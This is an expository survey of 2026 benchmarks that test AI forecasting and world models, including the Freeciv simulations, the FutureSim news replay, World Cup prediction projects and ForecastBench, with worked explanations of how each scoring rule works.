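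For a numerical question, the forecaster gives five values, which it expects the outcome to fall below with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Lee and colleagues score them with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be *z* or less, and *x* is the actual outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*x* ≤ *z*])² d*z*

The bracketed term is 1 if the outcome is at most *z* and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. A forecaster who is certain of a single number gets a penalty equal to the size of its error. If it is certain that Komi will have 25 cities and Komi has 31, the penalty is 6. Lee and colleagues divide city scores by 40, which makes this 0.15.

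The models did poorly on the yes-or-no questions. Answering 0.5 every time would give a Brier score of 0.25, and the average scores of nine selected models ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their combined average was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, but 0.287 for events 150 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, both worse than always answering 0.5. Misreading the report doesn't explain this, because the same models made almost no mistakes when asked about the state of the game at turn 60.

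The models particularly underestimated disasters. On the longest forecasts of a civilization's treasury, about half of the outcomes fell below the models' 10th percentile, when only about 10% should have. Real disasters are too rare for researchers to measure such errors quickly, but a simulator can produce as many as they need.

Ten people also tried 24 of the numerical questions. Their average forecast scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over the five possible ranges. Lee and colleagues treat this pilot as a check that people can do the task. It is too small to show whether people or models do better.

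### The same world with one thing changed

ForecastBench-Sim's most distinctive feature is its paired worlds. Lee and colleagues copy a saved game at turn 60, make one change, such as turning a civilization into a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the copy run. They ask the models the same questions about the original and altered games, and score each answer against what happened in that game.

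Asking whether a civilization would grow if someone made it a republic differs from asking whether republics usually grow. Civilizations that become republics on their own may be richer or more advanced to begin with, and might have grown just as fast under another government. Statisticians write the chance of growth among civilizations that happen to be republics as P(growth | republic), and the chance when somebody imposes the change as P(growth | do(republic)). A forecaster could learn the first perfectly by watching thousands of games and still be wrong about the second, which it needs to advise a ruler or choose its own next action.

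Lee and colleagues measured whether a model's forecasts for the altered game were closer to the outcome than its original forecasts would have been. Each of the nine models improved on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 on the Brier score for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. For comparison, suppose that a change raises the probability of an event from 0.4 to 0.6. A forecaster that ignores the change has an expected score of 0.28, and one that fully accounts for it has 0.24, a gain of 0.04. But the gain on a single question is either +0.20 or −0.20, depending on whether the event happens, so distinguishing this gain from chance would take about 100 independent questions. Lee and colleagues propose running each game many times with different random events and scoring forecasts against the share of runs in which the event occurs, which would remove most of this noise.

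Lee and colleagues also checked whether simply adding an "if" to the question affected the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the original questions and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing. With the republic condition, its score worsened to 0.360. The model therefore responded to the content of the condition, but 0.360 is much worse than it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time, so the result doesn't show that it understood the consequences. They call these tests demonstrations, not a full benchmark of interventions.

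### Does better prediction make agents act better?

If knowing what an action will do is useful, training a system to predict should also make it better at acting. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small language model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. They rewarded one copy of the model for predicting what it would observe after an action, a second for matching an observation taken from an unrelated moment, and a third at random, as if by coin flip. None of the copies practiced the household tasks during this training.

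| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed, possible actions listed | Tasks completed, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27% | 35% | 15% |
| Random reward | 53% | 30% | 14% |

Training on the wrong observations ruined the model's predictions but improved its actions almost as much as training on the right ones. When the model had to word its own actions instead of choosing from a list, the copy trained on true observations did the worst of the three trained copies. Che and colleagues found that all three compared alternative actions more often and got stuck in loops less than the untrained model. Some of the improvement may simply come from carrying out an action on more steps. Even with the list, the untrained model failed to do so on 63% of its steps, and training reduced this to between 14%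 and 20%.

The audit shows that most of the threefold increase in success rate between the first two rows of the table had a cause other than better prediction, so comparing those rows alone would overstate the benefit of prediction. The audit doesn't rule out that prediction can help an agent, because the model had only 7 billion parameters and nothing made it consult a prediction before acting. Che and colleagues also cite a Rubik's cube experiment by Gupta and colleagues, in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training.

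Even when an agent sees predictions before it chooses, they don't always help. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) reports that predictions raised success rates in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In ALFWorld, they made no difference to one type of agent and made another slightly worse.

Zeng and colleagues' agent depends much more heavily on its predictions. It writes a program that predicts the next state of the game and checks the program against everything that has happened so far. It then runs the program to search for a plan, which it carries out one action at a time. The agent uses commit-then-reveal testing as it plays, committing to the program's prediction before each action. If the result differs, it drops the rest of the plan and reconsiders. With Claude Fable 5, the agent scored 99.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 58.7% for the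 same model in an ordinary coding setup, where it could also keep notes and run programs. The score combines levels completed with the number of actions needed.

Zeng and colleagues then removed one part at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The complete agent scored 72.9%. Without the check before each action, it scored 52.4%, the largest drop. In one game, the agent without this check assumed it could reuse refueling stations that each worked only once, and it took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction before running out of energy. Removing the search for plans reduced the score to 59.2%. On one level, the agent without the search had a program that passed all 252 checks against past events, yet it took 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for the complete agent.

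AutumnBench has a similar example. Warrier and colleagues gave one program the true rules of every world, and it still scored below the human level on all three types of question. When planning, it searched only ten moves ahead, so it couldn't find a way to reach more distant goals. It filled in hidden cells by simulating the recorded actions from the start, without using the visible cells to work out which random events had probably happened. Accurate predictions seem to help most when an agent uses them both to compare possible actions and to notice when it is wrong.

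### Games and the world outside

Success on any of these tests may not carry over from a small, designed world to a messier one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the civilizations in Freeciv follow fixed programs, so skill at predicting them may not extend to adversaries who adapt as people do. They do have some evidence of a connection: across 30 models, scores for events 30 turns ahead had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on ForecastBench's real questions. Some of this correlation must reflect general ability, since more capable models did better on both. If general ability explained all of it, the published correlations imply that it would be about 0.43, so the two tests may also share something specific to forecasting. But the correlation fell to 0.17 for events 150 turns ahead, and 30 models are too few to settle the question.

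AutumnBench scores correlated at 0.89 with scores on a test of fixing real software problems, but at only 0.26 with scores on a mathematics competition. Warrier and colleagues expected this because programmers learn how software behaves by interacting with it. However, the comparison covers only six models, and the correlation with the software test was only 0.26 for change detection, the question type that depends most on what would have happened otherwise.

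The games may also be too familiar. Fourteen of the 43 AutumnBench worlds mirror known board games or puzzles. In Eleusis, "only face cards" was easier for models than "only aces, twos and threes", although the two rules are equally complex as programs. Freeciv's rules have been public for years, so a model may have learned what a republic does from text about the game. No text records what Komi will do in a newly simulated game, so the outcome hasn't leaked. But a model that recalls the rules of Nim and applies them correctly has a world model of Nim without having shown that it can build one from evidence. Warrier and colleagues keep some of their problems private, which stops models from memorizing answers but doesn't make a well-known game unfamiliar.

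Familiarity can't explain why Zeng and colleagues' agent beat the same model in a different setup, since both versions had whatever the model remembered. To test whether familiarity explains a single model's score, the examiner could change a familiar rule, much as Wang and colleagues reversed gravity for their networks. In Freeciv, for example, the examiner could make becoming a republic reduce trade instead of increasing it, tell the forecaster about the change, and ask for forecasts before running the game. A model that relied on what it had read about republics would then predict growth for the wrong civilizations.

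## FutureSim: replaying three months of news

Researchers can replay past events to a forecaster that doesn't know how they turned out, and vary what it can see, although they can't rerun world politics itself as they could a simulated game. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the first three months of 2026 to AI agents, which forecast the answers to 330 questions and could revise their forecasts day by day as news arrived.

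### How the replay works

The simulation starts on December 24, 2025. An agent receives a searchable store of 7.12 million news articles from 141 outlets and all 330 questions, such as who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. Its two basic actions are submitting a forecast and moving on to the next day. When it moves on, the new day's articles enter the store, which grows to 7.36 million articles by the end. The agent also learns the answers to any questions that have resolved and its scores on them. The last question resolves on March 28.

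The agent decides what to search for and which forecasts to revisit. In one run, GPT 5.5 took 3,700 turns and used 12.4 million tokens (word fragments). That is far more than it could hold in its context at once, so agents have to rely on notes saved in files.

Goel and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer with no live internet, to keep the answers hidden. Agents could open only articles dated up to the current simulated day. The articles came from an archive of dated copies of news pages, so later edits to a page could not reveal the answers.

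Goel and colleagues started with more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles, used a language model to write questions from them, and kept 330 questions. They dropped questions as too easy if models could answer them confidently from searches ending in June 2025. They also dropped questions that models still got wrong in April 2026 with the whole web available, because the recorded answer might be wrong. They removed some others because the answers were clear before January. One of these asked which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States over measles. The official notice naming Mexico appeared in January 2026, but a model with web search judged that public evidence had already made the answer clear in November.

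### A score for open-ended answers

The questions have no list of options. The agent names up to five possible answers and gives each a probability, and the probabilities may add up to less than 1. The score adapts Brier's rule:

Brier skill score = 1 − the sum over all answers of (*p* − *x*)²

Here *p* is the probability the agent gave to an answer, and *x* is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The sum covers every answer the agent named, plus the correct one if the agent left it out. Higher scores are better, unlike in the ordinary Brier score. An agent that puts 0.6 on the right answer and 0.3 on a wrong one scores 1 − 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.75. An agent that abstains scores 0, because it gave the correct answer a probability of 0, which subtracts 1. An agent that is certain of a wrong answer scores −1.

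In an example from Goel and colleagues, GPT 5.5 forecast who would be Nepal's new prime minister, giving Balendra Shah a probability of 0.34 and four other people 0.18, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. Shah became prime minister, so the forecast scores 0.51. If someone not on the list had become prime minister, it would have scored −0.17.

Skill scores are often improper, but this one is strictly proper. If the true probabilities of the named answers are π, the expected score is:

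expected score = the sum of π² − the sum of (*p* − π)²

The agent controls only the second term, which is zero when it reports the true probabilities. The first term can't be negative, so a well-calibrated agent has an expected score of at least 0, however little it knows. If the agent names a single answer, its expected score falls below 0 only when it states more than twice the true probability. An average well below 0 over many questions is therefore a sign of overconfidence, not just ignorance.

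### Which agents did better than abstaining

GPT 5.5 did best, with its top choice correct on 25% of the questions. It was also the only model whose forecasts on the first day scored above 0. When run in their standard software, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus still scored below 0 at the end, so they would have done better by abstaining.

An accuracy of 25% is better than it sounds, because the agents had to come up with the answers themselves and the easiest questions had been filtered out. It also does not measure how well AI forecasts in general. In a live contest in summer 2026, professional forecasters' lead over the best bots was too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

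Even GPT 5.5 was overconfident. About 248 of its 330 final forecasts were wrong. Of these, 27.4% (about 68) gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 0.5, and 9.1% (about 23) gave it at least 0.75. A calibrated forecaster with 23 wrong answers at 0.75 or above should have at least 69 correct ones in that range, and one with the other 45 wrong answers, between 0.5 and 0.75, should have at least 45 correct ones there. That makes at least 114 correct answers, but GPT 5.5 had only about 82 in total.

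The other agents failed in different ways. GLM 5.1 was seldom confident in a wrong answer, but it revised its forecasts less than any other model. Qwen3.6 Plus answered only 37% of the questions, and its score got worse during the replay as it grew more confident in forecasts it had already made. In early runs, Qwen and DeepSeek submitted forecasts on the first day and then kept advancing to the next day without revising them, until Goel and colleagues added instructions to keep updating.

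Agents also sometimes treated their own old notes as fact. An agent might write down a tentative explanation or lesson early in the replay, take it as established weeks later, and build a confident forecast on it. Notes still helped on balance, since all three models that Goel and colleagues tested without them did worse.

Some of these failures depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory. Goel and colleagues built a harness that keeps notes on individual questions separate from general lessons, makes the agent update its notes before the day ends, and suggests a daily routine. The models that had scored below 0 finished above 0 in this harness. A FutureSim score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and a negative score doesn't show that the model can't do better.

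The way an agent schedules its work can also affect its forecasts. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed several weeks of news and market data to newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6. In one task, which involved maintaining a set of forecasts, agents that set themselves recurring alarms did worse than agents that decided after each session how long to sleep. The agents with recurring alarms woke most often and kept pushing their forecasts toward 0 or 1, which left many of those forecasts confidently wrong.

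### Separating knowledge, search and updating

A final score mixes what the agent knew at the start, how well it searched, and how well it revised its forecasts. Because a replay can be repeated, researchers can change one of these and leave the others mostly alone. Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 under four conditions:

| Condition | Top choice correct | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 24.8% | above 0 |
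| No new articles after the first day | 17.9% | below 0 |
| A fresh forecast for each question, one day before it resolves | 31.2% | about the same as the ordinary replay |
| The same, but with only one search, using the question's title | about half of 31.2% | far below 0 |

The second row shows roughly how well the agent could do with its initial knowledge and old news. The third shows how well it could do with nearly all the news and no earlier forecast to hold it back. The ordinary replay's accuracy was about halfway between the two, so the agent seems to have missed much of what it could have learned. However, the fresh forecasts had another advantage, because the agent could concentrate on one question at a time. They also named the right answer more often without clearly improving the Brier skill score, so only the accuracy results suggest that day-by-day updating hurt the agent's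 forecasts.

Goel and colleagues compared how well models update their forecasts by starting them all from Qwen3.6 Plus's weak first-day forecasts. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen barely improved. This suggests that GPT 5.5's lead in the main results came largely from its better first forecasts. No model raised its score to 0, even though the simulation repeatedly reported their negative scores and they could have reached 0 immediately by withdrawing the inherited probabilities.

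"Initial knowledge" in these tests still includes whatever the agent can find in millions of old articles. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what models know without search by replaying 230 events from March to June 2026 to 12 models. It graded their forecasts with a multi-outcome Brier score, where lower is better. Spreading the probability evenly over the options scored 0.771. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.650 from memory and 0.554 with search, so its background knowledge improved its score slightly more than searching did.

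Ye and colleagues also tested whether agents benefit from seeing their earlier beliefs. Some runs started afresh at each date, and others carried forward a notebook with the agent's previous assessment. The notebook cut research costs by a median of 24% for the five proprietary models, but it improved forecasts for six of the 12 models and worsened them for the other six. This result is less favorable to memory than Goel and colleagues', perhaps because Ye and colleagues' agents dealt with one event at a time and could redo the research at each date.

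### What a path of revisions can show

The day before a question resolves, news reports may make the answer nearly obvious, so a correct forecast at that point may show only that the agent understood the reports. The sequence of earlier forecasts is more informative. An agent with a good model of Nepalese politics should change its forecast a lot after an election result and very little after a routine rally. Each event changes the situation much as an experimenter would, and the agent's revision shows what it expects to follow from that change.

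We can check a path of forecasts without knowing the right probability on any given day. A rational forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. If it expects to be at 0.8 tomorrow, it should be at 0.8 today. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this test to language models by measuring whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction of the change. If high forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is entrenching its views rather than responding to evidence.

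The same principle limits how far forecasts should move. Take movement to be the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty to be *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty, a result of Augenblick and Rabin that *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses to test human beliefs. Three paths with the same start and finish show how it works:

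| Forecasts over time | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

All three earn the same score on the final forecast. A forecaster whose paths usually look like the second row is overreacting to news that it then has to discount. One whose paths usually look like the third is reacting too slowly, since each small rise makes another one likely. A single path can't establish either fault, because even a perfect forecaster will sometimes get news that points first one way and then the other, so the test requires many questions. It also doesn't measure knowledge, since a forecaster that says 0.5 and never moves would pass.

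Goel and colleagues do not report this test, but their run without new articles comes close to it. GPT 5.5 had almost nothing new to learn and should have had little reason to become more certain, but its revisions kept reinforcing its existing forecasts, and its score ended up below 0. A model can also grow more confident without forecasting better during a single research session. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) recorded two models' probabilities as they researched questions from three sets. Both models grew more confident on all three sets, but one improved its Brier score on only two.

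*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with 1,613 news items and compared each model's change in probability with the human crowd's. The models often moved in the right direction, but much too little. They had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's best models. This method doesn't penalize a model for staying uncertain about an event that was uncertain at the time. But it treats the crowd's reaction as correct, and the crowd may have been reacting to something other than the chosen article.

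Ye and colleagues found that newer models' forecasts improved most when the most new evidence had appeared. The average Brier score fell by 0.071 from one date to the next when there was a lot of new evidence, and by only 0.007 when there was very little. These agents kept no notes between dates, so the improvement shows that they can use new evidence but doesn't show that they can revise an existing belief.

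It is harder to tell whether an agent worked out what a piece of news implies or copied the conclusion from a journalist. If an article reports an election result and calls Shah the favorite, both kinds of agent will raise Shah's probability. Centaur had a similar problem, since it could follow participants' choices without working out the reasons for them. In a replay, researchers could easily remove articles that contain predictions or expert opinions and see whether the agent still makes the same revisions.

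### Agents against Polymarket

Some of the FutureSim questions matched markets on Polymarket, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. GPT 5.5 was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl, which had $700 million in trades, and on Portugal's presidential runoff. It was much worse on the Grammys and on a British parliamentary by-election. On Nepal, its revisions came shortly after the market's, a delay Goel and colleagues attribute to the lack of social media posts in the article store. These few examples can't show which forecaster is better overall.

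Newer replays with later models report averages, and they disagree on whether models trail the market. In Ye and colleagues' test, the market scored 0.498 and the best model 0.546 (lower is better). The market's score also improved more between the first and last thirds of an event, by 0.159 compared with 0.064 for the models. But *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) found that leading agents matched Polymarket on 54 questions, and the best three did slightly better. Those agents could search a screened version of the live web as well as an archive, which may have narrowed the gap, although 54 questions are too few to be confident about small differences. Bettors can also use information that never reaches a news archive, so a market's lead doesn't necessarily mean that bettors reason better from the same evidence.

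### What a replay costs

A fair replay mainly requires that the model's training ended before the events. Goel and colleagues chose models that met this condition, though stated training cutoffs and the date filters on search tools aren't always reliable. A set of questions also becomes unusable for newer models as training cutoffs move forward. FutureSearch, a company that runs its own replay benchmark, lists models with cutoffs as late as May 2026, and the training data for such a model could include the answers to every FutureSim question. These models need questions about more recent events, so their scores can't be compared directly with GPT 5.5's 25%.

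A model can gain an advantage from recent training even if it has seen none of the answers. FutureSearch points out that a model trained closer to the test dates knows more about current news, which helps it search for the right things. This knowledge is really useful in forecasting, but an examiner could mistake its effect for better reasoning.

Replays are quick but can be expensive. A FutureSim run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus, plus up to $50 for grading. A full run of FutureSearch's benchmark with the newest models at maximum effort would cost more than $6,000. Even with about 1,900 questions, FutureSearch could not tell whether Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 performed better. FutureSim has 330 questions, so it can detect only fairly large differences between agents.

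All the questions come from one news outlet, and about three quarters concern international politics, war or sports. An agent might perform quite differently on questions about business or science. Writing questions from published articles also favors events that happened. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost points by assigning probability to answers such as "no new appointment", which is often a sensible forecast in real life but rarely makes a news story.

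The results also depend on two language models. Goel and colleagues used GPT 5.5 to help check the questions, which may have tilted the selection slightly toward ones it could research well. DeepSeek V3.2 decides whether an agent's answer means the same as the recorded one. It should accept "David Raya" for "Raya", but not "a goalkeeper". If it wrongly rejected a correct answer to which an agent had given a probability of 0.6, the agent's score on that question would drop from 0.84 to −0.36. One such mistake would change the average over 330 questions by less than 0.004, so occasional random errors matter little. It would matter more if the grader regularly misjudged the way one model words its answers.

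## Live forecasts: the 2026 World Cup, ForecastBench and Metaculus

The answer to a live forecast does not exist yet, so testers do not have to hide it from the model as they do in a replay. The 2026 World Cup suited live tests unusually well. Between June 11 and July 19, 48 teams played 104 matches, each with a known kickoff time, a clear result and published bookmakers' odds. Several research groups independently collected AI forecasts before the matches.

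### What the World Cup projects asked

Two of the projects have almost the same name. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) had six models fill in a betting card before every match, giving one answer to each of seven questions, including the result, the exact score and whether both teams would score. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 systems for more detail, including lineups, scorers, cards and shots.

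*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) introduced WC2026-Agents, in which four AI assistants gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss and could place a virtual bet of up to $100. *AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026) collected one forecast of the entire tournament from each of ten assistants. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models forecast every match at three times, with and without web search and with two prompts, which produced 8,736 forecasts. *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann, 2026) gave a single model several roles, including a statistician and a reader of team news.

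| Project | Deadline | Information allowed | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCup Arena | Before each kickoff | Team dossiers, a bookmaker's handicap, web search | Points for correct answers |
| WorldCupArena | 24 hours before each match | A shared package with any available odds (nine systems) or web search (four) | Weighted mix of many measures |
| WC2026-Agents | About 24 hours before each match | Web search | Brier score, log score, betting profit |
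| AI World Cup | Once, before the tournament | A shared data snapshot, with web search discouraged | Points for matches, groups and knockout rounds |
| LLM-SoccerArena | Start of each stage, then 24 and 2 hours before each match | Web search on or off | Brier score |
| Varghese and colleagues | About 20 hours before each of the last 56 matches | Web search, but no betting odds | Points weighted by stated probability |

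The deadline mattered most where models could search the web, because a model that answered after kickoff could simply look up the score.

### Level with the bookmaker's favorite

In WorldCup Arena, the six models predicted the correct result in 63.9% of matches on average, compared with 64.4% for always picking the bookmaker's favorite. The models picked the favorite in 86% to 90% of matches, and only Claude Opus 4.8 did better than always picking it, by two matches. A majority vote of the six models was right in only 65.4% of matches, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

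Wang, Bian and colleagues also criticize the models for predicting only 8 to 14 draws when 27 occurred. But a sensible forecaster who can name only one result will rarely name a draw. If one team has a 45% chance of winning, the other has 27% and a draw has 28%, the best single answer is the first team, though more than a quarter of such matches will end in a draw. When Schröder and colleagues asked for probabilities, the models gave draws an average of 24.7%, only slightly too low.

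A bookmaker's odds have to be converted into probabilities before they can be compared with a forecast. Odds of 1.60 on one team return $1.60 for a winning $1 bet, which implies a probability of 1/1.60, or 62.5%. If the odds are 4.00 on a draw and 5.70 on the other team, the three implied probabilities add up to 105%. The extra 5% is the bookmaker's margin, and dividing each probability by 1.05 gives 59.5%, 23.8% and 16.7%. Ding and colleagues scored these market probabilities alongside those of the four assistants. Their Brier score adds the squared errors for all three outcomes, so a forecast of one third for each outcome scores 0.667.

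| Forecaster | Correct top pick | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.806 |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.803 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.814 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.820 |

None of the four assistants beat the market on Brier score, although Grok and Claude did slightly better than the market on log score. All four made the same top pick in 92% of matches.

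The age of the odds also affects such close comparisons. For the knockout matches, Ding and colleagues used opening odds, the first that a bookmaker offers, so the assistants probably had more recent news. Three of the four assistants beat the market's Brier score in that stage. Schröder and colleagues used closing odds, the last before kickoff, and compared them with forecasts made two hours before the match. Gemini scored 0.497 and the market 0.498. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) describes a fairer procedure, in which researchers recorded Polymarket prices when the models made their World Cup forecasts.

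Wang, Gui and colleagues found a slightly larger advantage for their best system, which predicted the right result in 70.7% of matches. A group of human fans managed 69.7% and one bookmaker 68.3%, but these figures cover somewhat different matches and deadlines. All 13 systems predicted that Spain would beat Cape Verde 3–0 or 4–0, but the match ended 0–0. The market had given Spain an 89% chance of winning. One surprise doesn't show that 89% was wrong, but it does show that the systems' forecasts were far from independent.

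### How the knockout stage decided a ranking

In AI World Cup, the ten assistants scored between 246 and 270 points on group-stage matches, but between 0 and 242 in the knockout stage. Their total scores therefore correlated at 0.986 with knockout points and only 0.055 with group-match points. Perplexity Pro led before the knockout stage but finished ninth, while GPT-5.5 Thinking rose from sixth to first. GPT-5.5 Thinking was the only assistant to pick Spain, which beat Argentina 1–0 in the final.

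The points system made this likely. A correctly predicted finalist earns 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 12 = 32 points for reaching the successive rounds, and a correct champion earns another 20. A perfect prediction of one group match earns at most 11. A strong tournament forecast should earn some credit, but much of this ranking depends on a few teams and a final decided by one goal.

Perplexity Pro and Grok received the lowest knockout scores, both zero, probably because the scoring program had no usable knockout forecast from either assistant, not because they forecast badly. Under the published rules, any complete forecast should earn at least 32 points. Only 16 of the 48 teams miss the first knockout round, so a list of 32 must include at least 16 correct teams, worth two points each. Shianifar and Faiud say that their test partly measures whether an assistant can follow a demanding answer format.

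Rankings based on single matches also depended on the scoring method. Wang, Bian and colleagues added up the same answers in five ways and got three different winners. Claude ranked first on the full scorecard but fifth when each day of the tournament counted equally.

### When a forecaster can copy the odds

A program that downloaded the odds and removed the bookmaker's margin would have had the best Brier score in WC2026-Agents, without any model of football. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) calls this problem piggybacking on human forecasts, where a model may match skilled people because it has found their predictions. A model that must commit to a forecast before the match can't copy the result, but it can still copy the odds.

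The World Cup models had ample opportunity to copy the betting odds. WorldCup Arena included a bookmaker's handicap, which identifies the favorite, in every prompt. In WC2026-Agents, each assistant's probabilities for the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. Claude mentioned the odds in all of its explanations and Gemini in only 12%, but Gemini's probabilities followed the market almost as closely.

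Such a correlation does not prove copying, because two good forecasters who separately study the same teams will also tend to agree. Gemini may have used odds without mentioning them, or it may have reached similar numbers from the teams' recent results. The score would be the same either way, so an examiner needs a different test to find out what the model can do by itself.

One such test is to withhold the odds, which Schröder and colleagues did indirectly by switching off web search. One day before the match, the models' average Brier score was 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it. Without search, the models could not have copied current odds, but they kept about 85% of their improvement over a forecast of one third for each outcome. Most of their skill therefore came from what they had learned about the teams in training, which could include old odds and other people's opinions. With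 search on, their explanations mentioned odds far more often, but also recent form and injuries, so the gain of 0.023 can't be attributed to odds alone.

Varghese and colleagues let their model search but told it not to use odds, bookmakers' predictions or betting advice. The version given team news included the exact score among its three guesses in 23 of 56 matches, the same number as the market. Three fixed guesses based on historical scoring rates would have included it in 14. The main score multiplies the points for each guess by its stated probability. The version given team news scored 1.066 on this measure, and the market scored 1.033.

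That small lead probably comes from the scoring. The formula never penalizes a forecaster for raising its probabilities, so it is not a proper scoring rule. The news reader gave its three guesses a combined probability of 38.6% on average, compared with the market's 35.9%. Raising the market's probabilities by the same proportion would give the market a score of about 1.11, ahead of the news reader. The ban on odds was only an instruction, and no filter stopped the model from reading an article that quoted them.

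### Scoring the improvement over the market

An examiner who can't reliably withhold the odds can record them and give credit only for doing better. Let *m* be the market's probability when the forecaster commits, *p* the forecaster's probability, and *x* the outcome:

improvement = (*m* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)²

A forecaster that copies the market scores zero on every question. If the market gives a team a 0.6 chance of winning and a forecaster gives it 0.7, the forecaster gains 0.07 when the team wins and loses 0.13 when it doesn't. On average, the forecaster gains 0.01 if the true chance is 0.7 and loses 0.01 if it is 0.6. The forecaster can't change the market's part of the formula, so its best strategy is still to report the probability it believes.

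The virtual bets in WC2026-Agents were a rougher version of this test. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's favorite and lost 18% of the money it staked. Grok almost always backed the favorite and made a profit of 10%. Betting $100 on the favorite in every match would also have returned 10%, because favorites won somewhat more often than their odds implied. Grok's profit is therefore not evidence that its forecasts were better than the market's.

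Odds combine the judgments of many people, some with large sums at stake. A knowledgeable forecaster working alone may well do worse, so failing to improve on the market is not evidence of ignorance. Withholding the odds measures what a forecaster can work out without them, while scoring the improvement over the odds measures whether the forecaster adds anything to what people already know.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

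ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a much wider range of events. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated statistics such as share prices and economic data. The other half are "market questions" from four forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket. Systems on the main leaderboard may use any tools they like and must submit before the outcomes are known. (Researchers have also used ForecastBench data to study leaked answers in backtests.)

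ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from them. The best came from the company Cassi AI. If its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a lead at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

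The superforecasters and the AI models answered different sets of questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty. It acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, makes two sound objections, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the dispute. The first is that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human score from two years earlier. The second is that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they usually do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts.

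Good Judgment also raises the problem of copying. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, worked out how well a pure copier would do. The leaderboard converts an average Brier score *B* into an index:

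index = (1 − √*B*) × 100

Always answering 0.5 gives an index of 50. Dominus put the index for market questions in August 2026 at:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| A copier of the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

Without the market price, the baseline models, which had no search or other tools, barely beat a constant forecast of 0.5. When given the price, they did far better, but still worse than if they had repeated it unchanged. A reader who saw only the score of 68.1 might think the models were fairly skilled.

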